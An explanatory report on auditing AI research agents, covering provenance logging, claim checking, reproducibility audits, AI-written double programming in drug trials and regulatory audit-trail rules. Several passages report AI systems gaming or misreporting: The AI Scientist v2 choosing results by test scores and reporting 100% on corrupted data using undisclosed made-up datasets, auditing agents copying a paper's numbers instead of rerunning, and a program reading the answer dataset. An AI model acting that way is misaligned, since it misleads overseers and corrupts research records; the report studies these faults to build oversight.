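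The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers Opus reported. The judge tested traceability about 2.4 times per paper, mostly on headline figures, so it may have seen the numbers that the agent reported most carefully. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. An auditor can guard against this bias by picking numbers at random from the whole paper.

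### What logs and code add to the paper

Some faults can't be found by checking each reported number on its own. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run a research project and write it up. These systems try several versions of an experiment and choose one to report. They should use training and validation scores to choose, and use the test data only for a final measurement, because the best of many test scores is partly luck.

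Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every score, then reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards, when it had the best test score. A reader who sees only the chosen candidate's results can't tell that test scores influenced the choice, but the logs also contain the rejected candidates' results.

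In another experiment, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a valid method should score about 80% or 70% at best. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had used a sample of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

To measure how much the records help an auditor, Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four faults: a convenient choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misleading metrics, and selective reporting. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They had added some of the faults themselves.

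| What the auditor received | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The experiment supplied both together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

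A false-alarm rate of 30% would be a problem in practice. If one project in ten had a particular fault, then among 1,000 projects the auditor would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more than a year old.

### Reading the code and running it

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAgent, an auditor that also runs the experiments behind a report. ReAgent lists each claim in the report with its dataset, settings and result, and looks for the code that should implement it. It then runs the relevant experiments and compares the output with the report. It may correct a file path or install a missing library, but it may not change the method.

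The test material came from AutoSOTA, an automated research system with 188 released repositories, each with a report and code. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of them, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the other 96, several Claude models suggested possible problems in the code, and Shen and colleagues then established the right answers by hand.

The code in 28 repositories had at least one problem, most often a method that differed from its description. One report credited an improvement to one technique, but its evaluation code used another. Reruns reproduced the reported results for 33 repositories, but eight of those had code that didn't support the report's claims. An auditor who only reran the code would have approved all eight, while ReAgent found seven of them by reading the code.

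| Auditor (all using GPT-5.4) | Right about the code | Right about the rerun | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' method, adapted | 31% | – | – |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 42% | 79% | 35% |
| ReAgent | 78% | 91% | 71% |

ReAgent's accuracy was 78%, but an auditor that approved everything would score 71%, because 68 of the 96 repositories had no problem in the code. That auditor would catch no faults, whereas ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 faulty repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. The method adapted from Luo and colleagues caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 66 of the sound ones.

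ReAgent distinguishes failed reruns from contradicted results. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun produced 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It recorded the case as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

This distinction matters because most failed reruns have innocent causes. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers. Each paper's authors had first stated which command produces each result, how closely a rerun should agree, and which results nobody else could reproduce, for example because the data are private. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but 68 of those failures needed no action from the authors. The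 other 17 failures and three of the 48 successful checks did need action. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, sometimes without seeing a full reproduction.

### How often developers release the evidence

Outside auditors depend on what developers publish. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 runnable research systems. Of these, 83% release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records) needed to repeat a particular run. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and not random, but two readers agreed more often about released files than about matters of interpretation, such as how autonomous a system is.

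For most of these systems, an outsider has the paper and the code but not the logs. Luo and colleagues didn't test that combination. The code may be enough to expose leaked test data, but it can't show how many versions the agent tried before choosing one to report. Without the seed, a rerun may also give a different number even if the agent reported the original result accurately.

### Can one agent audit another?

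An auditing agent may share the author agent's mistakes, such as mistaking a standard deviation for an error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human annotators saw. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than their word-matching program did. But it also approved 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source, while the program approved only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers.

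The program and the language model make different errors, so they work well together. Of 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, both approved 52, and 51 of those were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify the numbers it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review.

The comparison of judges also supports the objection. GPT-6 Astra judged the benchmark and was also one of the nine agents in it. Its own papers passed most often, 11 times out of 15. When both models judged a sample of 30 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed six. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, which is some evidence that Astra wasn't just favouring its own work. Each judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded a paper again, so rerunning one judge would not have revealed their disagreement. A judge from another company is a better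 test, though even separately written programs can share a mistake.

Auditing agents can also skip the run, like the models in Gurram's study. Dong and colleagues describe a benchmark in which agents sometimes returned the numbers from the paper they were supposed to reproduce when missing files made reproduction impossible. An overseer can prevent this by hiding the reported results from the agent that does the rerun, then using ordinary code to compare them with the new results. The auditor's run needs an execution log for the same reasons the original run does.

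The original files also need protection from the auditor. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes two kinds of audit agent. One can read the research record but has no tools for writing or editing files. It can still use shell commands, which can normally change files, so its sandbox has to block such changes. The other can run new analyses, but it has read-only access to the original files and saves its work in a separate folder so that nobody can confuse the audit's output with the evidence.

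Auditors sometimes accuse authors wrongly. Dong and colleagues mention a project at another machine-learning conference whose organisers declared a paper's result incorrect. The organisers later withdrew the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In Dong and colleagues' own audit, human reviewers had to approve each issue before a paper's authors saw it.

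## Tracking agents in scientific workflows at Oak Ridge and at an X-ray instrument

Auditing is easier when software records which run produced each number, as AiiDA does for materials scientists. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne, extends this idea to AI agents. It puts an agent's prompts, responses and decisions in the same record as the surrounding sensor readings and simulations.

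Some agent frameworks log prompts and responses, but they usually keep these logs separate from the rest of the workflow. A reader can see what the model wrote, but not which sensor reading it was responding to or what the laboratory did with the answer.

### The W3C PROV model

PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes a process with three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file or a table. An activity is something that happened, such as one run of a program. An agent is the person, organisation or software responsible, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

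Named links connect the nodes. The table applies five of them to the AI agent that looked up a company's top five customers.

| Link | Meaning | Sales example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity read an entity | The script run read the customer rows |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The script run produced the top-five list |
| wasInformedBy | An activity relied on another activity | The script run relied on a database query |
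| wasAssociatedWith | An agent was responsible for an activity | Claude was responsible for the script run |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent was responsible for an entity | Claude was responsible for the list |

PROV has no special category for a prompt or a language model, so PROV-AGENT adds them as subtypes of PROV's three basic kinds. An AI agent is a type of PROV agent, tool executions and language model calls are activities, and prompts, responses and the agent's decisions are entities. The record of each model call also includes the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. If a tool's result depends on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects the two.

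### A 3D printer's decisions as a graph

Oak Ridge is developing a workflow in which an AI agent helps control a metal 3D printer. The printer builds a part in layers, and sensors collect data on each one. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts how different settings would affect the next layers, and another program scores the options. The agent then uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose one based on the scores, its previous decisions and guidance from users.

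For layer 2, the graph contains these nodes and links. The activity is in the middle of each line, and the arrows follow the flow of data:

- experiment setup → sensor driver → sensor data 2
- sensor data 2 → physics model → control results 2
- control results 2 → evaluation → scores 2
- prompt 2 → call to GPT-4o → response 2
- scores 2, control results 2 and decision 1 → agent's tool → decision 2

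A wasInformedBy link also connects the agent's tool to the call to GPT-4o.

To find out what led to decision 2, an auditor follows the links backwards. The agent's tool produced the decision from the scores, the control results and decision 1. The scores and control results trace back through the evaluation and the physics model to the sensor data and experiment setup. The wasInformedBy link leads to the prompt and response. If the prompt contains the right scores but the response gets them wrong, the error began with GPT-4o. If the scores were already wrong, the auditor continues back to the physics model and the sensors.

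Suppose that GPT-4o did misread the scores. The auditor can follow the links forwards to find which later outputs its answer could have affected. The faulty response fed into decision 2, the agent's tool used decision 2 when choosing for layer 3, and so on to the last layer. A print can have thousands of layers, so a mistake near the start could have affected nearly every decision. The links don't show whether the mistake changed any of them. An engineer could test that by correcting decision 2 in the saved prompt for layer 3 and calling the model again several times.

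This forward query follows only the chain from one decision to the next. A bad setting also changes the metal, which in turn affects the next layer's sensor readings and scores. A complete trace would need a link from each decision to the layer the printer made with it.

Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They showed that the graph can answer such questions, but not that it has helped anyone find a real fault.

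### How Flowcept captures the data

The data come from Flowcept, an open-source system developed at Oak Ridge. A developer adds a one-line marker, called a decorator, above a Python function. Each time the function runs, Flowcept records its inputs and outputs, and can also record where it ran and how busy the machine was. A similar decorator for agents' tools also links each run to the agent, and a wrapper around the language model saves every prompt and response. Flowcept can also monitor databases, message queues and file systems without changes to the program.

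*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes an example record from a chemistry workflow on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The program had calculated the energy needed to break a carbon-hydrogen bond. The record contains the two fragments left after the break, an energy of 98.65 with no unit, start and end times 0.06 seconds apart, the name of the machine and the status "FINISHED".

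To avoid slowing the calculation, the program holds its records in memory and sends them in batches to a separate service, which stores them in a database. Neither paper measures how much the recording slows a workflow, so a laboratory with a time-critical control loop would have to test this itself. Records still in memory may be lost if the program crashes, which is when an investigator would most want them.

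The version of Flowcept that Souza and colleagues describe saves only an AI agent's name and identifier. PROV-AGENT can store the version of each tool's code, but if that version is not recorded, the graph would not show whether someone changed the tool between layers.

According to Flowcept's *Publications*, Oak Ridge researchers have also used Flowcept's stream of records to coordinate several agents during experiments. A wrong record can then mislead the agents during an experiment as well as anyone who audits it afterwards.

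### Asking a language model about the records

Few scientists want to write database queries, so the follow-up study tested whether a language model could write them. A user asks a question in plain language, the model turns it into a short program, and the program searches a table of recent records. The model sees field names and some example values but not the full records, so the prompt stays small however many tasks the workflow runs.

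The researchers wrote 20 questions with correct queries and had two of the tested models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, score all the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.06 when its prompt described only its role, the table and the output format. Adding worked examples and a description of the fields raised the score to 0.56. Adding written guidelines, such as which field to use for time ranges, instead of the field descriptions raised it to 0.92, and including all three gave 0.97. The model took about two seconds to respond.

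The 0.97 score is probably optimistic, because the researchers had revised the guidelines on the same test workflow until they were satisfied with the results, and GPT-4 was judging its own answers. Claude Opus 4, as judge, gave GPT-4 a score of 0.91.

A chemist then asked ten questions about ethanol while the workflow ran on Frontier. Eight answers were right or partly right. In one of these, the agent found the correct number for a bond energy but labeled it kilojoules instead of kilocalories, which makes the bond seem about four times weaker than it is. The record contained no unit, so the agent had to guess.

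Another question was how many atoms the original molecule had. The agent answered 81, although ethanol has nine. The records were right, but the agent's query added up the atoms in every molecule in the table. Ethanol has eight bonds, and breaking any one of them leaves two fragments with nine atoms in total, so the sum was 9 + 8 × 9 = 81. The interface shows users the code of each query, so a chemist who reads code could have spotted the mistake.

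The study's models are all more than a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors. But the study tested only searches of a table, and Souza and colleagues write that queries that follow many links through a stored graph need significant further work. Both audit questions about the printer require such queries, so it is safer to write the queries once as ordinary code and test them than to have a language model write new ones each time.

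### Who decided what at the X-ray instrument

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes VISION-CC, a team of AI agents that directed X-ray measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours, one scientist and the agents mapped how tiny semiconductor rods pack in a thin film. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to specialist agents that handled the instrument, the analysis, the choice of measurements and the reports.

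The language models wrote and adjusted three programs that run in a loop, rather than controlling each measurement directly. One uses a statistical model to choose the next position on the sample, another moves the sample and takes an X-ray image, and the third extracts numbers from the image. The programs log every measurement under a sequence number.

That execution log shows where the instrument measured, but not who chose the search area or why. To record that, the researchers kept all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents. After the sessions, Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections from the messages and linked each decision to the idea it adopted and the code that carried it out. The table gives the range across the three sessions.

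| Share of | Scientist | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 16–19% | 67–72% |
| Ideas | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Decisions on ideas that someone else had proposed | 51–55% | 35–44% |

The lead agent made most of the decisions, but many were about its own ideas. When one participant proposed something and another decided on it, the scientist made the decision slightly more than half the time. Choosing a file name and changing the scientific goal count equally in these shares, so they don't show who had more influence on the results.

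In the third session, the scientist set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the positions found the fault in its code and fixed it. An auditor who read only the settings would have concluded that the finer spacing was in use, but the logged positions show that it wasn't.

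The reconstruction is less reliable for single decisions than for overall shares. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. A chain counted as confirmed only if every link and every name in it was right. When the researchers kept only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share of decisions that drew on someone else's input fell slightly, from 42–52% to 37–46%. Anyone who needs to know who approved a particular movement of the instrument should still read the original messages.

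The code edits are firmer evidence because, for each edit made with the agents' editing tools, the transcripts include the old and new text, the time and the author. The audit linked 226 of the scientist's 557 decisions to such an edit. The first edit typically came three or four minutes after the decision.

### Measurements that nobody can rerun

An auditor can rerun the analysis of a saved X-ray image but may not be able to repeat the measurement. Luthra and colleagues point out that a sample can change over time, and that measuring it can alter it irreversibly. A second measurement at the same spot would then be of a changed sample, even with identical code and settings. If the two results disagree, the auditor can't tell whether the first was wrong or the sample has changed.

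VISION-CC chooses each position based on the results so far, so a small difference in one reading can change where it measures next. A repeat session could therefore map different parts of the film even if nothing went wrong in either one. Time on such instruments is also scarce, so a laboratory may not get a second session soon.

The log therefore has to preserve what a rerun can't recover, including the raw images, the position and time of each exposure, the instrument's settings and the calibration data. In one session, the scientist gave the agents an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector, and the analysis agent found the error from a measurement of a standard material. If the log includes that measurement, an auditor can repeat the correction years later. Measuring a freshly made film is also useful, but it is an independent reproduction rather than a rerun because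 no two films are identical.

Outsiders can check only part of this work so far. Luthra and colleagues have published the software, some of the images from one session and an edited excerpt of that session's audit record. The full audit data are available on request, subject to the laboratory's security rules.

### What the graph leaves out

A provenance graph contains only the steps that the recording software captures, and it doesn't show where a step is missing. During the VISION-CC sessions, the scientist could still type commands directly into the instrument's control program or stop a motor by hand. Such actions bypass the agents, so the agents' transcripts don't include them. Flowcept misses any function that lacks a decorator, unless a service it monitors picks up the effects.

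An overseer can look for missing steps by comparing the graph with a record from a separate system. If the detector saved 461 images and the graph contains 460 measurements, somebody took an image outside the loop. An agent that can edit its own tools could remove a decorator, so the overseer should keep the recording code where the agent can't change it.

When nobody installed recording software beforehand, links between tool calls have to come from ordinary logs. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a firm link when a tool call mentions a filename or other identifier that an earlier call returned. The system treats weaker evidence, such as a value that appears in both calls, as a possible link. A language model can then suggest changes, which the system keeps separate from the firm links. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links in ten logs by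 hand for testing, but they give no accuracy figures yet. Matching values can mislead here for the same reason they can tie a number in a paper to the wrong run.

Even a complete graph may not explain a decision. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that a record of task B following task A doesn't show why a model chose B over C. At a minimum, the record also needs the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold it applied and the resulting choice. GPT-4o applies no fixed threshold when it chooses a printer setting, so the explanation in its response is the closest thing to a rule.

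The explanation a model writes for a decision may not be the real reason. Souza and colleagues include an example query for the reasoning behind a decision, but the graph can return only what the model wrote. Luthra and colleagues are careful to base their account on visible messages and actions, not on the agents' internal reasoning.

An auditor can test a model's stated reason for a choice if the log contains the full prompt. For example, if a model's output gives a setting's high score as the reason for choosing it, the auditor can lower that score in the prompt and call the same model version several times. If the model keeps choosing the setting, the score was probably not the reason. The auditor can't run this test once the provider withdraws that version.

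### Recording claims and their evidence

A graph can trace a report to its draft and dataset without showing that the data support the report's claims. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose giving each scientific claim its own record. The record contains a pointer to the evidence, the value the agent read from it, and the result of any check.

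In one example, a draft reports a value of 87.4. The claim's record points to the results of run 7, where a checking program finds 84.7, so the claim fails. A reviewer could list every failed or unsupported claim in the final report and start with those, without reading thousands of model calls. The failed check stays in the log even if somebody later corrects the claim. When a laboratory has to hide private data, the log still shows that the evidence exists, so a reviewer can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence.

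Yin and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and it depends on two difficult steps. The first is finding all the claims in a report, and an agent that does this may leave out the weakest ones. The second is linking each claim to the right evidence. If an agent reports the result of a single run as an average and links the claim to that run, the two numbers match. Only a checker that recalculates the average from all the runs would catch the error.

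### Letting dependencies control the work

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, go further and use the graph to decide what runs. Under their method, which they call execution lineage, each step declares its inputs in advance and can read nothing else. The system then computes a fingerprint for the step:

k = h(s, x, k₁, k₂, …)

Here h is a hash function, s is the step's specification, x is its input, and k₁, k₂, … are the fingerprints of the steps it directly depends on. The system reuses the saved result if the fingerprint hasn't changed. Otherwise, it reruns the step and everything that depends on it.

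Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, tested this on a policy memo about expanding online medical appointments. They first changed some material about staff recruitment that the memo didn't depend on. Their system left the memo untouched in all three runs. An ordinary agent that received the old memo and the current sources rewrote the memo every time, and added irrelevant recruitment material in two of three runs. When the researchers also told the agent what had changed, it added such material in all three.

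They then changed the criteria for the memo's recommendation. Every system updated the memo correctly, but only theirs kept the supporting documents fully consistent with it. Their system took 74 seconds, compared with 31 to 39 for the ordinary agent.

The evidence is thin because the test covered only two tasks, with three runs of each. Only the new system received the dependency graph, and a system that reruns only dependent steps will leave an unrelated memo alone by design. The test still shows that knowing what changed was not enough for the ordinary agent.

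The main advantage for an overseer is that the graph can't omit an input if the system actually blocks everything a step hasn't declared. PROV-AGENT and claim records, by contrast, depend on someone recording the right links. But execution lineage doesn't check whether a result is correct. If a step misreads its input, its fingerprint stays the same, so the system keeps reusing the wrong result. A claim record with a good checker could catch the error, so the two proposals would work well together.

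Execution lineage is harder to apply to physical experiments. If engineers corrected the sensor data for layer 2 of a printed part, the system would mark every later decision as out of date, but it couldn't redo the layers already printed. The scientist using VISION-CC changed the measurement loop 23 times during the sessions, and each change would have required declaring the dependencies again.

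### Packaging the record for others

RO-Crate is a standard for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of what each file is and how the files relate. Outsiders need both the files and the links between them to check a laboratory's work. Yin and colleagues suggest exporting claim records to RO-Crate and PROV, but keeping the evidence links and checks in separate fields, because converting them to plain text would lose their meaning.

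*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes research software from the company AIPOCH that exports an agent's session as a package with RO-Crate metadata. The package distinguishes steps the agent planned from steps it ran, and files a user attached from files the software opened. Each review applies to one version of a file, so approval doesn't carry over to later edits. If the sender leaves out a file, the package lists it as unavailable.

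The developers tested this on a session with a wrong first result, a reviewed correction, a later unreviewed revision and a planned step that never ran. The export and import kept all four distinct. In a separate case, they reran a saved script offline on its saved input, and it reproduced two tables byte for byte. But an ordinary, thoroughly documented folder also contained the evidence for all seven of their inspection questions. A small laboratory could therefore start with a well-kept folder, though someone would have to read it to check it, whereas software can check a standard package automatically.

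## Audit records for drug trials, company accounts and high-risk AI

A drug company's records have to satisfy a regulator, so it has less choice than a laboratory in how to package them. When a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug, it relies on tables of results, such as the average change in symptoms in each treatment group. Programmers follow a written specification to turn the trial data into analysis datasets, then calculate the tables from those datasets. Agents can now write the programs for both stages.

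### The US audit-trail rule

The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 governs the electronic records behind such an application. Its central provision, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and the FDA can inspect and copy it.

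Suppose a clerk corrects a patient's weight from 27 kg to 72 kg. The audit trail has to keep the original 27 kg and the time of the correction. If the clerk types over the number in a spreadsheet that keeps no history, the company breaks the rule even though 72 kg is right.

The rule requires an independent record, so when an agent does the work, the system that stores the data has to write the audit trail. But a trail of changes to records can miss the most important decisions. If an agent's program drops 12 patients from an analysis dataset, the trail shows which account created the dataset and when, and someone still has to read the program to find the exclusion.

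The same provision requires companies to validate their systems, limit access to authorised people and hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures. If an agent works under a programmer's login, it is hard to tell which of them did what. The agent should have its own account, and a named person should answer for its work.

### Double programming

An audit trail can't show that the numbers are right. Drug companies often check them by double programming, in which a second programmer writes a new program from the specification without seeing the first, and software compares the two sets of results. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that such checking takes 30–50% of all programming effort.

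According to Yan and Zhang, the FDA does not require double programming but does require appropriate controls on data integrity. International clinical trial guidelines allow companies to check the riskiest work most thoroughly. *From Automation to Audit-Readiness*, by Cytel, a company that runs trial analyses, recommends full double programming for high-risk analyses, peer review with automated tests for medium-risk ones, and mostly automation for the rest.

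In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications, the FDA also takes a risk-based approach. It asks a company to define what a model is for, judge the consequences of a wrong output and collect evidence in proportion to the risk. Yan and Zhang instead rely on general guidance about computer systems and data integrity, and one of the documents they cite concerns drug manufacturing.

### Claude as the second programmer

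Yan and Zhang, who work at the drug company Merck & Co., tested whether Claude could be the second programmer. They used public data on 254 patients from an Alzheimer's trial and did the work as personal research. Claude first wrote a plan listing each variable's source, the rule for calculating it and any gaps in the specification. For the date of first treatment, for example, it planned to use the date of each patient's earliest dose and noted that the specification didn't mention incomplete dates. After a person reviewed the plan, Claude wrote the programs in Python.

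The table compares Claude's datasets with validated ones from the original project.

| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Average match | Worst variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Adverse events | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Time to an event | 254 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Cognitive test scores | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% |

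In the worst-matching variable, Claude's program assigned about 1,100 test scores to a different visit than the validated dataset did. All 13 of the study's logical checks still passed. One check confirmed that each patient's change equals the score minus the baseline, which is true whichever visit the score is assigned to.

Yan and Zhang trace all the mismatches to gaps in the specification that Claude had flagged in advance. This explanation doesn't fit their own figures for the laboratory results, where Claude flagged no gaps but its labels for low, normal and high values differed in about 1,400 records.

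Claude's program also read the validated dataset, which contained the answer. The specification required small trial sites to be combined into one group but did not define how small a site had to be, so the program used the dataset to work out the rule. In a real trial, the company would block the second programmer's access to that file. An automatic code review caught the problem, but it was one of 207 findings, most of which concerned style, such as overlong functions.

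The whole process took about 84 minutes, compared with an estimated three to five days for a human programmer. A person spent 46 of those minutes reviewing the plan, an average of 20 seconds for each of its 138 entries. That is very little time, given that Yan and Zhang describe this reviewer as the one truly independent check.

The experiment measured how often Claude got the right answer. Double programming is meant to expose a first programmer's mistakes, but the experiment had no first programmer, so it could not measure how many Claude would expose. A better test would plant errors in one set of programs and count how many the comparison finds. It should also use unpublished data, since Claude may have seen this trial's datasets in training.

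### Shared mistakes in separately written programs

Comparing two programs misses an error only if both produce the same wrong result. Suppose an analysis has 1,000 variables and each programmer gets 20 wrong. If the mistakes are independent, both programmers will be wrong on an average of 0.4 variables (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). If half of the second programmer's mistakes repeat the first's, ten wrong variables will pass the comparison.

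In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

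If program i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. This predicts about 127 shared failures in a million inputs, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, although 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

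About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, some programmers testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Using two universities didn't prevent such overlaps. Knight and Leveson had tested and corrected the specification beforehand, and they didn't think it had caused any of the shared faults.

They did not conclude that separate programs are useless. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. A drug company can also stop and investigate a difference, so it doesn't need to know immediately which program is right.

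Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models in five agent systems. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. According to the specification, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has radius 1, but the one through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

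Switching to another agent system or programming language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

They also let groups of three programs vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one program accounted for 56% of all the failures, and outvoting that program explains much of the improvement. When at least two programs in a group made the same mistake, the vote didn't help, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

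### Are two copies of one model independent?

The most direct evidence comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have brought. On average, voting raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, whereas independence would have raised it to about 95%.

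When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues read some of the faulty code and found that programs which failed on different inputs often had the same fault.

Two copies of one model therefore don't count as independent programmers, even if they run on separate accounts and have no access to each other's work. Yan and Zhang acknowledge this. The copies still tend to misread the specification in the same way. The risk of a shared misreading is probably greater in a drug trial than in these experiments, because Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with unambiguous specifications.

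A second program from another company's model is better evidence, though it is still far from independent. The human reviewer can help more by deciding how to read the ambiguous rules before seeing the agent's plan, since a plausible plan is easy to approve. A human programmer is still worth the cost for the trial's main result. Human programmers also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson found, but they probably don't share all of an AI model's tendencies.

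### What an outside auditor must be able to follow

Financial auditors call a similar check reperformance. The auditor repeats a calculation or control that the company's staff carried out. For example, calculating the interest owed on a loan from the loan contract is an independent reproduction, while running the company's spreadsheet again is only a rerun.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets rules for the auditors' own records. The version of its *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires the records to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work and its results. That person must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

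Several of the detailed rules would suit agents well:

- Auditors must identify the items they inspected. They can record, for example, that they started with invoice 452 and took every 40th one, so that someone else can select the same invoices. An agent's log should likewise contain its selection rules and random seeds.
- The file must include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion. An agent that tries four analyses and reports one would have to keep a conflicting result from the other three.
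- If the file doesn't show that the auditor did the work, a spoken explanation is not enough. An agent's later account of what it did deserves the same treatment.

The board's background notes to the original rule, PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, add that an initialled checklist doesn't prove that anyone carried out the steps. Similarly, the completed to-do items in the Intel sessions didn't prove that the agent had checked its work.

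A drug company could apply the same test by giving the record to an experienced statistician who hasn't worked on the trial. A record of thousands of raw tool calls would probably fail the test even if it were complete. The PCAOB also requires auditors to organise the file and link it clearly to the significant findings. For a trial, that would mean linking each published number to its program, data and reviewer.

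Auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days they may not delete anything, and they may add material only with the date, the name of the person adding it and the reason. Part 11's audit-trail paragraph does not require a reason, although an inspector who finds a changed weight will want to know why it changed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

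*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

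Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, names data protection law as a possible source of exceptions.

These duties do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, left the logging articles unchanged but postponed them:

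| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
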